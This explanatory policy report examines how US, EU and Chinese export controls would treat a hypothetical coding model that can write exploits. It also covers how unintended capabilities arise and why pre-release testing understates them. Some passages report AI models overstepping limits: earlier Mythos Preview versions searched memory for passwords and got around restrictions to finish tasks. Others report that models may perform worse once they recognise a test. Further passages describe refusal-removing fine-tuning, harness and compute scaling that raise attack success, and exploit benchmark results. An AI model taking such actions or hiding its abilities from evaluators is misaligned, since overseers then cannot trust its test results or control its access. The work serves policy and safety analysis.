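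An explanation from Model M of how to defeat a particular defence might be technology under 4E001.c. BIS would have to show that the explanation contained information necessary for writing intrusion software and that this information was not already public. The exclusions would also cover an explanation given to the people responsible for fixing the flaw to help them fix it. The finished exploit would normally be EAR99, so a customer abroad might need a licence to receive the explanation but not the working code. Even if the explanation were controlled, Model M itself would still be EAR99.

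### Europe's definition of cyber-surveillance items

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use goods includes the same Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, so Model M would probably fall outside them for the same reasons. The regulation also has a category of "cyber-surveillance items", which are dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

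Under Article 5, such an item needs a licence, even if it is not on the EU list, if a national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must notify the authority.

Article 5 is an end-use control, but it covers only items that meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, including its design test. Suppose a foreign police force used Model M to write programs that search intercepted messages for critics of the government. Article 5 is meant to prevent this kind of use, and a good coding assistant might write such programs well. But Article 5 does not apply, because the company did not design Model M for covert surveillance. The regulation's other end-use controls deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction and certain military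 uses.

### China's draft controls

China has used function-based entries for AI before. In 2020 it added speech and text recognition, and technology that analyses data to recommend content to individual users, to its list of restricted exports, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). A general-purpose model can recognise text, but classifying it by that function gives little indication of how powerful it is.

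The draft of 16 October 2026 from China's commerce and science ministries is much broader. It would add 40 technologies, including 23 for AI, to the national catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements in the whole draft.

China's proposed AI export controls use several kinds of test. According to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, one proposed ban covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, so it depends on the training data. Another covers AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence, so it depends on designed function.

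The restrictions depend more on size and performance. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they cover the core technology, including weights and source code, of two groups of models. Models in the first group have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Those in the second rank among the world's top 10 on measures that include performance, usage and safety. KSL also mentions the size threshold and leading capabilities, but not the data condition. Under that condition, a very large model trained only on harmless text might fall outside the first group.

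Suppose a Chinese company had made Model M. The model has 500 billion active parameters, a quarter of the draft's 2 trillion threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each piece of text. If Model M used a quarter of its parameters at a time, it would have 2 trillion in total and would meet the size threshold, whether or not it wrote exploits.

The ranking test comes closer to measuring capability, but it compares one model with others. Model M could leave the top 10 because rivals released better models, while remaining just as good at writing exploits. A small model that was excellent at writing exploits and mediocre at everything else might never enter the top 10.

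The draft may also contain a more direct test. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the proposed controls include technologies that enable AI to generate and modify malicious code autonomously. This description could include any model with that ability, in which case the controls would cover a Chinese Model M whatever its maker had intended. It could also mean only technology developed to give models the ability, in which case the controls would miss Model M, as 4D004 does.

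Until the revised catalogue takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision came with such a system, and suggests the government wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration is required for transactions that include assigning ownership abroad, licensing the technology to a foreign company and passing control of it to a foreign owner. A company could complete any of these commercial transactions without knowing everything its model can do.

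### Open weights

The US export regulations do not cover published material, so an exporter does not have to classify a published model under the control list. BIS confirms that this exclusion applies to material related to intrusion software. If the second company posted the weights of its narrow exploit model on a public website for anyone to copy, 4D004 would no longer apply to those weights, even though the company designed the model to write exploits and said so.

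Developers often call a model "open-weight" because users can download it, but some licences limit who may redistribute the weights or require each user to apply for access. Such a model might not count as published, because the exclusion for published material applies only to material that people are free to pass on. If a company fine-tunes a published model to write exploits and keeps the new weights private, the exclusion does not cover those weights, and the company would have to classify them, probably under 4D004.

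China's draft also favors open models, though less completely. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Global Times reports that companies that register would receive automatic licences for exports involving open-source development. The government would then have a record of those exports, which BIS does not get under the US exclusion.

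## How does a model acquire capabilities its developer did not intend?

Model M's developer chose the training text, the practice tasks and a way of scoring the results, but did not build each of the model's abilities separately. The training process changed the weights in whatever way improved the score. Any ability that improves the score can develop this way, including one the developer did not intend, and some of these abilities have uses very different from the ones the developer had in mind.

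### What training rewards

Training usually begins with the model predicting text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error, called the loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens. The formula is not specific to coding, chemistry or any other function, but skill in each of them makes some text easier to predict. For instance, a model will better predict the rest of a report on a software flaw if it can work out what the flaw would let an attacker do.

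Models trained only on proteins show this effect clearly. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that these models group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being given these properties. The models' probabilities also correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein, although the models were not trained on mutation data.

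After the prediction stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. For a coding model, the task might be to repair a program, and success might mean the program passes its tests. Because the reward depends on the result, training also reinforces methods the developer did not have in mind.

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, may have acquired some of its hacking ability by pursuing rewards in training. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, by a machine-learning researcher who blogs as uberdavid, argues that the model often got a better reward by finding and breaking an assumption that a system's designers had made, much as an attacker does. Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model, and uberdavid calls the argument speculation. But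 the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes similar behavior. When earlier versions met an obstacle, they sometimes searched the computer's memory for passwords or tried to get around its restrictions. Anthropic is fairly confident that they were trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

### Skills that carry over

A skill a model learns on one kind of task can help with another if the two have a similar structure. Researchers call this transfer. For example, repairing code, explaining it, translating it into another programming language and attacking it all involve following a value through a program to see where it goes wrong.

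Transfer can reach further than specialists expect. Biologists have generally assumed that general-purpose language models do badly on raw protein sequences. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that several leading models showed an emerging ability to work from the sequence alone on tasks such as locating known functional regions in a protein and noticing when a mutation had disabled it. The paper did not compare the models with specialised methods. Xinming Tu, a researcher at Phylo, made such a comparison in November 2026 and found that Anthropic's latest models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

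New training can also damage old skills. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose model to produce protein structures. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. A developer therefore has to measure the side effects of training, because improving a model at one task may not improve it at a related one and may change its other abilities.

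### One skill with opposite uses

An unintended capability may also be the intended skill put to a different use. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. A starting value far enough out of range made a calculation overflow and crashed the machine. An engineer has to understand the flaw fully to add the missing check, and an attacker needs the same understanding to crash the machine by sending a bad value.

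Software that predicts which compounds are toxic can be used to avoid them or to find them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, demonstrated this for an arms control conference. Its researchers changed software that normally avoided toxic compounds so that it searched for them instead. Within hours, it had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. Nobody made any of them, so the predictions for the new molecules remain untested.

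The researchers had worked on drug discovery for decades, and wrote that the thought of such misuse "had never previously struck us". One of them, Fabio Urbina, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the process "wasn't any different" from the company's earlier searches for new drugs.

Somebody modified the software in this case, whereas Model M needed no such modification. A control on software "specially designed or modified" to find poisons might therefore cover the modified version but not the original, even though the original already contained nearly everything the modified version needed.

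### What Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of an unintended capability is Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the day the model was announced, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

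Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly" train the model for these skills means only that it did not aim its training at them. The training text may still have contained many exploits. It almost certainly contained some, because when the team asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, the model referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that people had already published. Anthropic was also watching for these skills and regularly tested its models for them.

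Anthropic had released its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, only two months before the announcement. A month after that release, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that its success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero.

### What the tests measured

The two models can be compared on several tests, including Anthropic's own. Two others are academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for which *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results in May. Another is The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to take over the network.

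| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, several hundred attempts | A working exploit for a flaw already found | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Open-source projects, about 7,000 entry points | Full control of the program's execution | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | Running any code the attacker chooses | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
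| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | Running unauthorised code through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| The Last Ones, 10 attempts | Completing all 32 steps of the attack | 0 (16 steps on average) | 3 (22 steps on average) | AI Security Institute |

The Firefox result has the most striking ratio but needs the most qualification. The exploits ran against a test program that imitated part of the browser, without its sandbox or several other defences. According to the system card, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. Overall, it could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. Mythos Preview was therefore much more reliable than Opus 4.6, but its 181 exploits were not 181 different discoveries.

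In the test on open-source projects, Anthropic ran each model once at each entry point and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused many basic crashes but only one at the third level. Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten separate, fully patched programs.

ExploitBench is harder to dismiss because it left the sandbox of Chrome's JavaScript engine switched on. A program scored the results, with no human or AI judge, and the benchmark's authors checked the transcripts of the runs that Anthropic carried out. One other model, using its developer's own supporting software, ran code of its choice by exploiting 2 of the 41 flaws. ExploitGym covered more kinds of software but switched such defences off, and gave each model two hours per flaw. Including successes through a flaw other than the intended one raises the totals to 36 for Opus 4.6 and 226 for Mythos Preview.

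These benchmarks use flaws that people had already found, so a model might be recalling a published solution. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues had the model look for unknown flaws in real software. Their prompt was essentially one paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them.

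The model found a flaw in software that keeps virtual computers separate from one another, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. An outside tester also found that the model could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox by any new method.

The AI Security Institute also tested shorter tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the institute's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the model could take over a small, poorly protected network once inside, but not what it could do against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second network, which simulated industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the institute later recorded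 3 completions in 10 attempts by the version that Anthropic released to its partners.

### A clear gain in exploits, a less clear one in finding flaws

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

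The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still difficult enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may have found more flaws partly because they searched much more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

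This complicates the idea that repair and attack depend on one skill. Both begin with understanding the flaw, which Opus 4.6 could already do. To take control of a machine, an attacker must also combine the flaw with other techniques in a long sequence without making a mistake, and only the next model could do this reliably. Testing how well Opus 4.6 found and fixed flaws would alone have given little indication of how well its successor would exploit them.

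In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra, tested without its usual safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% (157 successes) on ExploitGym for Mythos Preview. It's harder to say whether OpenAI intended this result, since the company had earlier released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model made for security work, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

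Anthropic did not intend Mythos Preview to have this skill, but detected and disclosed it. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies early access, because of "capabilities we've observed" in the model. An export control list entry based on disclosed function would therefore cover the model, but only because Anthropic tested for the skill and chose to publish what it found.

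### Protein design by general-purpose models

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose language models had an unexpected ability to design proteins. Its researchers had suspected that such a model might already be able to do this, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. They tested several models without access to specialised biology models or the internet. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the newest matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools.

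The company then had some of the designs made. GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Specialised models had supplied the amino acid sequences for these shapes and helped choose which to make, so the result is evidence that GPT-6.2 can design shapes, but not that it can carry out the whole process. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 was given protein shapes and wrote the sequences itself, and 123 of 296 proteins attached.

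Some scientists suspect that the model partly reproduces proteins from its training data. However, 38 of the 123 successful sequences matched the original protein at only 30% to 50% of positions, which is evidence against this. OpenAI has not said what biological data it used, so it is hard for anyone else to tell how much of the model's success comes from memorization.

The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the ability was unintended. If OpenAI chose large amounts of protein data so that the model could design proteins, then protein design was part of the model's designed function. If the ability came from general text and reasoning, it was a side effect. OpenAI also makes a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, whose designed function clearly includes such work. For GPT-6.2, a regulator applying a test of designed function would need the company's internal records.

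The ability is also uneven. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predicting a whole protein's structure, while ESMFold2, a specialised model, scored 0.93. Someone who tried that task first might have concluded that general-purpose models were of little use for protein work.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers may be able to predict abilities that improve gradually, but Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities, which they called "emergent", appear only once a model's size or computing power passes some threshold. Below the threshold, models do no better than chance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the examples.

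Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can show a sudden rise, while a finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct token, rises smoothly.

A model's ability to complete exploits could seem to appear suddenly even if the model improves steadily at the individual steps. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must work, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete fewer than one exploit in a thousand attempts. At 86% per step it will complete about 5%, which is Model M's success rate, and at 97% it will complete just over half.

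Schaeffer's argument explains the jump, but the jump can still cause harm. An exploit that fails at the nineteenth step does not let anyone in, so the all-or-nothing score is what matters to the computer's owner. The AI Security Institute's test shows a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview completed six more steps on average and finished three times in ten. Tracking completed steps would have given better advance warning than tracking finished attacks.

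### Predicting skills before training

Before training a model, developers can predict its average loss fairly well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely recommended formula:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other quantities from earlier training runs. The term e is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Model M's developer could have used the formula, with N = 5 × 10^11 and D = 2 × 10^13, to estimate how well the model would predict text, but not how often it would write a working exploit.

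Predicting particular skills is harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which accuracy on specific tasks often followed a simple curve as training compute increased under controlled conditions. Noisy scoring, emergent abilities and differences between companies' training methods often break this pattern under realistic conditions. Training after the prediction stage adds uncertainty because it often brings out latent abilities. Two models trained with similar amounts of compute can therefore differ widely in what they do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also describes reliable prediction of specific skills as an unsolved problem.

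Mythos Preview's general capabilities may also have been surprising. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues from an index of many benchmarks, not just security ones, that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the exploit skills came from general improvement. It also means that a forecast of those skills based on the trend in general ability would probably have been too low.

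### Was the capability foreseeable anyway?

A sceptic could object that "unintended" excuses too much, because a company that trains a model on enormous amounts of code and rewards it for solving hard programming problems has little reason to be surprised when it can attack software. Carlini and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that exploit writing mostly consists of combining well-understood techniques, and that "it should be no surprise" that language models are getting much better at it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy institute's analysis, notes that models had already shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025. Large developers expect such capabilities and plan for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that in July 2026 the company treated three new general-purpose models as high-risk in cybersecurity and in biology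 and chemistry under its own safety framework.

The objection is right about the kind of capability, but not about its degree. By 2026 the developer of a strong coding model should expect it to write some exploits, and if Model M went on sale after April of that year, its developer could not credibly claim that it never considered the possibility. But nobody could have derived Model M's 5% from its training plan, and Anthropic had recorded near-zero success with Opus 4.6, which was little indication of Mythos Preview's results. The degree would matter to a licensing authority because a model that produces one working exploit in twenty attempts is much more useful to an attacker than one that produces one in ten thousand.

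How easily developers can foresee a capability also varies by field. Despite decades of experience, the drug researchers in 2022 had not considered that their software could search for poisons, though the idea seems obvious in hindsight.

A developer can expect a capability without designing for it, so a test of designed function would miss even a foreseen capability. The objection therefore counts against the legal test more than against the claim that the capability was unintended. If a control list entry depends on purpose, a company that fully expects its coding model to write exploits also has a reason to leave them out of its plans and marketing, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the omission was deliberate.

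Replacing intention with foreseeability would not solve the problem, because classification would depend on what people expected of a model instead of what it could do. Almost every strong coding model would fall under a control on exploit-writing software, including models that turned out to be bad at it, while the drug company's software might not fall under a control on finding poisons because its makers had never thought of the misuse. Foreseeability is more useful as a reason to require testing than as a basis for classification. The developer of a coding model knows to test whether the model can write exploits, but cannot know how capable it will be until the model is trained and tested.

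## Why can testing before export miss a capability?

A single working exploit would prove that Model M can write one, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, received a poor prompt, needed a tool it did not have or failed by chance. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, specific to the tasks and conditions tested, and someone who tries harder or differently may get more out of it. Researchers call the work of bringing out what a model can do elicitation.

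*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about "a testing configuration" if it doesn't say how those abilities were elicited. It cites Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, as observing that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It gives the example of a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this behaviour until after the system's release.

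The lower bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. A model that took over the AI Security Institute's undefended network might still fail against a defended one.

### What a hundred failures can rule out

Suppose Model M's developer runs 100 independent attempts at writing an exploit and none of them works. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

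(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a system fails a task 100 times in a row, the developer can rule out success rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. In general, n failures in a row rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
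|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Model M) | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A hundred attempts would almost certainly have revealed Model M's ability, and 59 would have given a 95% chance of at least one success. But if the true success rate were 1%, 100 attempts would miss the ability more than a third of the time, while an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker with a copy of the target software can try each exploit on that copy first, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

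Real tests are rarely as informative as the formula suggests, because their attempts are not fully independent. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten tries at each of ten flaws, and the model can exploit a given flaw either every time or never. Repeated tries at the same flaw then add no information, so the developer has ten observations instead of 100. The upper limit rises from 3% to 26%, so the model might be able to exploit about a quarter of similar flaws.

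A small sample of tasks can also miss an ability that a larger one reveals. Cheng and colleagues recorded 15 successes for Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. A tester who picked 20 of the 898 flaws at random would have had about a 71% chance of picking none of those 15, and might then have reported that the model could not write exploits.

The 95% confidence also accounts only for chance, and it holds only if future users run the model just as the tester did, with the same prompts, tools and time. The formula gives no upper limit for a user who changes any of these.

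### How the design of a test can hide an ability

Every test has its own limits. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 300 turns to exploit each flaw. Models sometimes stop early, so one version of the benchmark adds prompts that encourage them to use the remaining turns. Cheng and colleagues reported a combined total of 21 successes for Mythos Preview across the versions with and without these prompts.

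Safeguards can also lower a score, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports results from the model with its safeguards on unless it states otherwise. For some of its risk assessments, Anthropic also used a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards.

Precautions during testing can have a similar effect. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. This is sensible, but a customer may well connect the same model to the internet. Ryan also reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with apparently minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or how possible answers are arranged.

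Some tests are too easy to measure the strongest models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what it could do, according to Cheng and colleagues. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were released within the next few weeks. An authority relying on public benchmarks on the day of the announcement would have had no adequate test of the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

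Sometimes evaluators get no usable measurement. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help, but could not. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a test of whether that model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic was less confident in the result because it had not brought out the model's full ability.

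Models may also perform worse in a test than in ordinary use, for instance because they recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses this concern. An authority should therefore treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one.

### More computation at the time of use

Once a model is on sale, its customers decide how much computing power to spend on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI Security Institute, examines what happens when this budget grows. It tests up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the study allowed 5 million. The limit was 50 million tokens for the institute's cybersecurity exercises and 100 million for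 its simulated company network.

The researchers ran each task five times. They let the model submit multiple answers, and when its working notes became too long, they had it replace the earlier ones with a summary. In the cybersecurity tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded but got no hints about partial progress. An attacker who runs an exploit on a private copy of the target gets much the same feedback.

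Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate what this year's can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has measured only part of what the model could achieve. For example, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated network at 100 million tokens.

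*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the effect across a wider range, comparing four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving across that range. The paper uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten contests out of eleven. Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is because if one user makes ten attempts and another makes one, and all eleven are equally likely to be the best, the first user will have the best one ten times out of eleven.

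An agent that learns from its earlier attempts can improve faster for a while than one that makes independent attempts, but it eventually improves more slowly. The user then does better to start several new sessions than to extend a long one. With either method, each further gain takes ten times as many tokens, but a wealthy customer can still use far more tokens than the developer did in testing.

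The effect of spending depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but did not meaningfully improve results on a set of defensive security tasks. A company that tested only the defensive uses of its model might conclude that spending hardly matters, even though it can make the model better at attacks.

### Tools and agent software

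A language model produces only text, so it needs additional software, often called a scaffold or harness, to run commands, read files and retry after an error. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from the AgentFlow project in which the same model completed from about 20% to 80% of a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it used.

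AgentFlow also searches for better harnesses automatically. In seven days on 192 graphics processors, it used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that allowed a sandbox escape. Few customers could afford that much hardware, though a government could.

A customer, a rival company or a hobbyist who publishes work for free could build a better harness for Model M. The developer would not have changed the model or exported anything new, and might not know that the harness exists. The developer's original test would still be an accurate record of what Model M did with the old software.

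### Fine-tuning and restored knowledge

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) mainly studies fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its knowledge of the subject, measured with harmless questions. The safety gap is the difference in this figure before and after the safeguards are removed.

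Suppose a small model can answer 40% of questions in some dangerous field, a large one can answer 80%, and the safeguards on each let through 5% of requests. Their effective capabilities are then only 2% and 4%, but would rise to 40% and 80% if fine-tuning made both models answer every request. The toolkit's study found that the gap between effective capability before and after fine-tuning widened with model size in both families of open models it tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The study covered only two families, and their safeguards were limited, but the result suggests that testing with refusals on is least informative for the most capable models.

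Fine-tuning a model for new skills is usually far cheaper than training one from scratch. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models, including fine-tuning, tools and better prompting. They estimated that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. These estimates describe much weaker models than today's, so they are useful mainly as evidence that the problem is not new.

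A developer can anticipate some of this by fine-tuning its own model before release. In August 2025, OpenAI did so with its open-weight model gpt-oss, training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copy performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold and had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Testing a fine-tuned copy is a better test of an open-weight model than testing only the unmodified version, but it covers only the fine-tuning methods that the developer thought to try.

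Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, much longer than models with more conventional protections. But they could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

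Filtering can therefore make knowledge hard to restore to the weights without preventing a model from using it. Such a model would appear ignorant of the subject in a test without a search tool, but a customer who added one could find that the model was able to use the knowledge. Filtering would probably help less with Model M, because its exploits depend on general skill with code, which the developer cannot filter out of a coding assistant.

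### Combination with other systems

A weak model can also form part of a capable system. Riegler and colleagues built one around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Model M's. The system also contained a detector for suspicious patterns in code, a collection of handwritten exploits and a tool that checked whether a program really crashed. The system found all nine weaknesses the researchers had planted in a target program.

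Without the handmade components, the same model caused a confirmed crash for none of the nine weaknesses and cited the right line of code for two. An authority that asked how many weaknesses the model could find might therefore get nine, two or zero. Most of the ability came from the other components, so it would be as misleading to credit the model with all nine as to dismiss the complete system because the model scored zero on its own.

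Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever controls such a system and can foresee what it will do should be responsible for assessing it. In their experiment, that was the person who assembled it. This seems right for a system that depends so much on parts other than the model, but it is little help to an exporter that must classify the model before anyone has assembled the system. The person who assembles it may also live in another country.

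### What developers disclose

Even when a developer has found an ability, the public and the export authority may not learn of it. The system cards that developers publish can be very detailed. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is 245 pages long and covers weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity, the model's behavior and its general skills. Its cybersecurity chapter is seven pages long, though a separate technical article gives more detail.

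The card gives much less detail about training. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic does not say how much of the data concerned software flaws, so, as with OpenAI's biological data, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer intended to train the skill. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found more generally that leading developers consistently report results on capability benchmarks but not on most safety benchmarks.

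Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave information out of public reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document that contains company secrets, information that could help attackers and preliminary analyses. *The Singapore Consensus* adds that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. A developer might also withhold information for worse reasons, such as to avoid losing customers or needing a licence. Someone who reads only the public version can't tell which reason explains an omission.

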